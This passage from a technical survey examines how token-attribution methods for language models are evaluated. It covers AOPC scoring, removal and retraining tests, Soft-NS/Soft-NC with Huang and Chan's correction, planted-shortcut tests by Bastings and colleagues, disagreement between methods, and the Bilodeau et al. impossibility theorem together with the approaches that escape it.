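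### The area over the perturbation curve

Liu and colleagues removed the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and combined the results into an area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If d(k) is the fall in the correct token's log-probability after removing the top share k, their formula amounts to

AOPC = ½ × 0.05 × [d(5%) + d(10%)] + ½ × 0.10 × [d(10%) + d(20%)].

They report falls as negative numbers, but the figures here are positive. Suppose one method finds the decisive token immediately, so the log-probability falls by 3 at all three cutoffs. A second method gets falls of 1, 3.5 and 4. The first scores 0.45 and the second 0.49, so the second ranks higher despite doing much worse at 5 per cent. The formula gives the 5 per cent result a sixth of the weight, the 10 per cent result half and the 20 per cent result a third. With different cutoffs, the first method could have ranked first.

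The formula does not divide by the width of the range, 0.15, although the paper describes its results as averages. Fisher Scope's score of 1.32 on LLaMA-3.2 1B could therefore mean an average fall of 1.32, which leaves about 27 per cent of the original probability, or one of 8.8, which leaves almost none. This ambiguity does not affect comparisons between methods. Random rankings scored between 0.18 and 0.42, and every attribution method beat them in all 12 model-dataset combinations. On LLaMA-3.2 1B with English passages, random rankings scored 0.26 and the five attribution methods scored between 1.19 and 1.32, so the methods differed far less from one another than from random rankings.

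### Objections to removal tests

One objection is that removal tests favour methods based on removal. Huang and Chan (2026) accept this for Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a revised version of the Grad-ELLM paper, they argue that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best possible method on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. Their own tests count changes in the predicted class instead, which they say may weaken the advantage.

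In those tests, Value Zeroing ranked first for Llama 8B and second for Mistral 7B on deletion, but third and sixth on insertion. This may be partly because the tests alter many tokens together, while Value Zeroing measures them one at a time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a fair reply to the objection. They define influence as the effect of removal, so a removal test measures exactly what their scores are supposed to predict. But when a method has learned from ablations, success on the test shows only that it predicts ablations well, not that it has found what the model relied on in some further sense. A good result is more informative for a method that never removes anything. Liu and colleagues make this point about their gradient scores, which use only the slopes at the original input and still predict the effects of removing whole tokens.

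A second objection is that removing tokens creates unnatural text. One response is to remove the top-scoring tokens from the training texts as well, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. The retrained model is used to text with gaps, but it is a different model and may have learned to rely on words that the original ignored. Pramanik and colleagues report, without giving figures, that HETA also came first in tests of this kind.

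The results also depend on what replaces the removed tokens. Liu and colleagues used zero vectors in their main test, and Walker and Ewetz used end-of-sequence tokens. When filler tokens were used instead of zeros, Integrated Gradients lost its one clear win over the Jacobian Scopes. Running a test with two or three replacements is an easy way to check whether a method's lead depends on the choice of replacement.

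A removal test can also produce small effects even when the ranking is right. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that removing the selected sentences could do only limited damage, whichever method selected them, because models can write plausible text from memory. Its tests included Wikipedia biographies, where a model may well know the facts already. A small drop is therefore weak evidence against a method unless removing some other selection of the same size causes a larger drop.

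The test has to match the question the scores were computed for. Nguyen proposes removing only the tokens that were eligible for a score, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring the same target. For example, if the scores measure which prompt words led to "noir", the test should not delete "Le chien est", which isn't part of the prompt. If the scores are for a whole answer, the test should rescore the original answer, because letting the model write a new one would test a different claim.

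### Scores spread over many tokens

Another response to the problem of unnatural text is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In the measures Soft-NS and Soft-NC, scores run from 0 to 1. Soft-NS keeps a token with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 usually survives. Soft-NC removes it with that probability. If D is the distance between the predicted distributions before and after the change, and D₀ is the distance when every token is blank, then

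Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀.

The distance used is Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. Suppose blanking the whole input moves the prediction by 0.8. If keeping mostly high-scoring tokens moves it by 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75. If removing mostly high-scoring tokens moves it by 0.6, Soft-NC is also 0.75.

Huang and Chan found that methods get a higher Soft-NS when they give high scores to many tokens, because they keep more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama 8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62, four gradient-based methods about 20 each and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while no established method got more than 0.089. Soft-NC was less affected, and random scores got 0.005 on it, about the same as the established methods.

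To correct the bias, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.3, and the average rises to 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

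The revised paper's new averages for the two smaller models make the corrected measures look more reliable. Random scores now come last on the keeping measure for both models, whereas the first version placed them second for Llama 8B. This supports Huang and Chan's argument that the measures do not simply reward spread-out scores. The support is weaker for the removal measure, where random scores still beat raw attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on Llama 8B.

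Grad-ELLM has the best average on the removal measure for both models. For Llama 8B, the lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scores 2.40 and raw attention scores 1.57. On the other four datasets, it averages 0.55, slightly behind raw attention and Value Zeroing, which both average 0.57.

The result also changes if the attention weights stay fixed at their values for the original text, so that the model cannot shift its attention when a token is removed. Grad-ELLM's average on the removal measure for Llama 8B then falls below that of every established method except ReAGent, although it still ranks first for Mistral.

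Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM is not the best method on every measure and that its strength is covering a broad range of evidence. Methods that give high scores to only a few tokens, such as input × gradient, are better at finding a small set of words that is enough for the prediction. This matters when choosing a method, because a citation needs a few decisive words, while an audit of everything that affected an answer needs broad coverage.

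They also report that attribution methods generally beat random scores only when π is above 0.5. They cannot say whether this is because the model needs most of the text to do the task or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

### Tests with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues avoid removal by training a model to use particular tokens. Their test works like this:

1. Choose a simple rule, or shortcut, that determines the correct label. For example, a review containing the invented token "#0" is negative and one containing "#1" is positive.
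2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, label the copies by the rule and add them to the training data. This made the datasets 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens for the first model and check whether the planted ones come top.

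The fourth step establishes which tokens the models use. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, BERT and an older recurrent network trained on mixed data predicted the label correctly at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on the original data did so 50 per cent of the time. Only the planted tokens predicted the label in these texts, so the models trained on mixed data must have used them.

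Besides the single-token rule, Bastings and colleagues tested a rule in which "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third token is present, and another in which the order of "#0" and "#1" determines it. They also inserted single tokens from these two rules into ordinary texts, without changing the labels, so that the models wouldn't treat every text with a strange token as special.

Two measures evaluate how well a method ranks the planted tokens. Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens. Mean rank is the rank of the last planted token on the list, averaged over texts. Suppose two texts contain two planted tokens each, and a method ranks them first and second in one text and first and seventh in the other. Precision at 2 is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, and the mean rank is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5.

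Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one method often considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or how a gradient is reduced to one number, could change the results considerably. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method by testing it on a planted shortcut of the kind one suspects. However, a method that finds an invented token may still miss a subtler pattern, such as reliance on word overlap between two texts.

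For models that generate text, researchers usually put the clue in the prompt instead of the training data. In the variable-assignment tasks used to test FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, for example, the known answer is the chain of assignments that leads to the value. Older methods did badly on these tasks in one paper and well in the other, probably because the two papers ranked different sets of tokens. Even when the correct tokens are known, researchers still have to choose which other tokens to rank them against.

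Planting a clue also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In the ContextCite test where the model refused even without the attacker's string, ranking that string first would have been wrong. Comparing the output with and without the clue, as in the fourth step, would exclude such cases.

### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compare four attribution methods on the same film review and BERT model. The name "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the gradient norm, a middling score from Integrated Gradients and the lowest from both input × gradient and LIME. An engineer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

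*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. The paper argues that most such reported disagreement is not informative, because the methods measure different things. It recommends first checking that the methods use the same target and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and ways of altering the input.

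Nguyen's comparison of targets supports this advice, because switching from log-probability to probability brought the correlation below 0.5 with the same method and model. In the "eastwood" example, the gradient norm has no sign and the other three methods do, so a word that counted strongly against the prediction could rank first by gradient norm and last by the others. If methods share a target and a baseline but still disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to the question, and the best way to find out which is to test the disputed words directly.

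Training can cause disagreement too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs. Suppose two equally accurate models use two correlated words, but one relies more on the first word and the other on the second. Faithful rankings would have to differ between the models, but stability requires the same ranking for both. This matters little when explaining a single trained model, because stability across models can be given up. It matters more for claims about what models of a certain type rely on.

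### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear, can be no better than guessing for some common questions. The class includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

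The question is whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when we change one input by up to δ from its actual value and leave the others alone. For example, a bank customer might ask whether a slightly higher income would improve their chance of a loan.

The theorem has two premises about the setting:

- **The baseline is far enough away.** At least part of it lies outside the range of changes the question is about. An all-zero baseline normally does.
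- **The models are flexible enough.** The class of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow simple, two-piece linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The conclusion is that no rule for reading the scores can reliably separate the two behaviours. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls. Let a be the rule's chance of being right for the rising model it handles worst, and b its chance for the falling model it handles worst. Then

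a + b ≤ 1.

Reading the scores can do no better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or always answering "rising", which gives 1 + 0 = 1.

Two single-input models show why. Let the actual input be 2, the baseline 0 and δ 0.5. The graph of each model consists of straight lines between the points in the table below.

| | Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
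| Rising model | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Falling model | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at the baseline, 0, so both models get a score of 1 even though they behave in opposite ways near 2. Lowering the rising model's output at 0 to −5 would raise its score to 7 without changing its behaviour near 2, which is what the question is about.

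In the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct to prove the theorem, every complete and linear method gives the input in question the same score. The proof therefore doesn't show why methods disagree, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents the theorem as an explanation of that. Agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients doesn't rule out this failure.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case covered by the theorem. For a family of simple polynomials with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also tested small trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changing one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost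 all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

None of the experiments used language models, and the theorem applies to only some of the questions people ask about tokens. It covers the effects of small changes to an embedding, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of inputs, such as all the numbers in one embedding. It does not cover the effect of moving a token's embedding all the way to the baseline, because the baseline then lies inside the range of changes. Complete and linear methods can still mislead about that effect, as the example of the twice-stated fact showed.

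*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem an unsurprising result about very complex models and offers its own proof that ordinary attribution fails for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. Its description of the theorem seems unfair, since the flexibility premise requires only two-piece functions away from the input. Its proposed remedy, scoring groups of inputs, is more useful. It would suit phrases such as "never fails", where neither word has a sensible score by itself.

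### What escapes the theorem

Complete and linear methods describe a model exactly if the model is itself linear. Plain gradients also avoid the problem, because they are not complete. In the example above, the slope at 2 is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use gradients to determine whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. Gradients can also fail for larger changes, for example when the output has reached a ceiling.

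Running the model repeatedly works for larger changes. To find out whether an input matters, we can try n random values within the range δ and see whether the output ever changes. If the model's slope is never steeper than L and the largest change in output is at least ε, the chance of detecting the change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs. For a language model, the equivalent is to make the edit one has in mind and run the prompt again, which is usually practical for a few specific edits but not for every possible one.

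Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because switching between experts breaks completeness. The method may still fail on such a model, even though the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

Nguyen tested the rankings separately on OLMoE-1B-7B, where the completeness errors were large. The test removed or restored 12 positions in order of their scores and compared the area under the curve with that of five random orders for each target. The attribution ranking beat random order on 91 per cent of targets under deletion and 78 per cent under insertion, whereas a useless ranking would have won about half the time. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Rejecting rankings whose scores do not add up would therefore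 discard many useful ones.

However, random order is a low standard, and the percentages do not show how large the margins were. The eligible tokens included the model's own most recent words, which usually strongly affect the next token. Ranking the latest tokens first might also beat random order most of the time, so comparing the attributions with that ranking would be a harder test.
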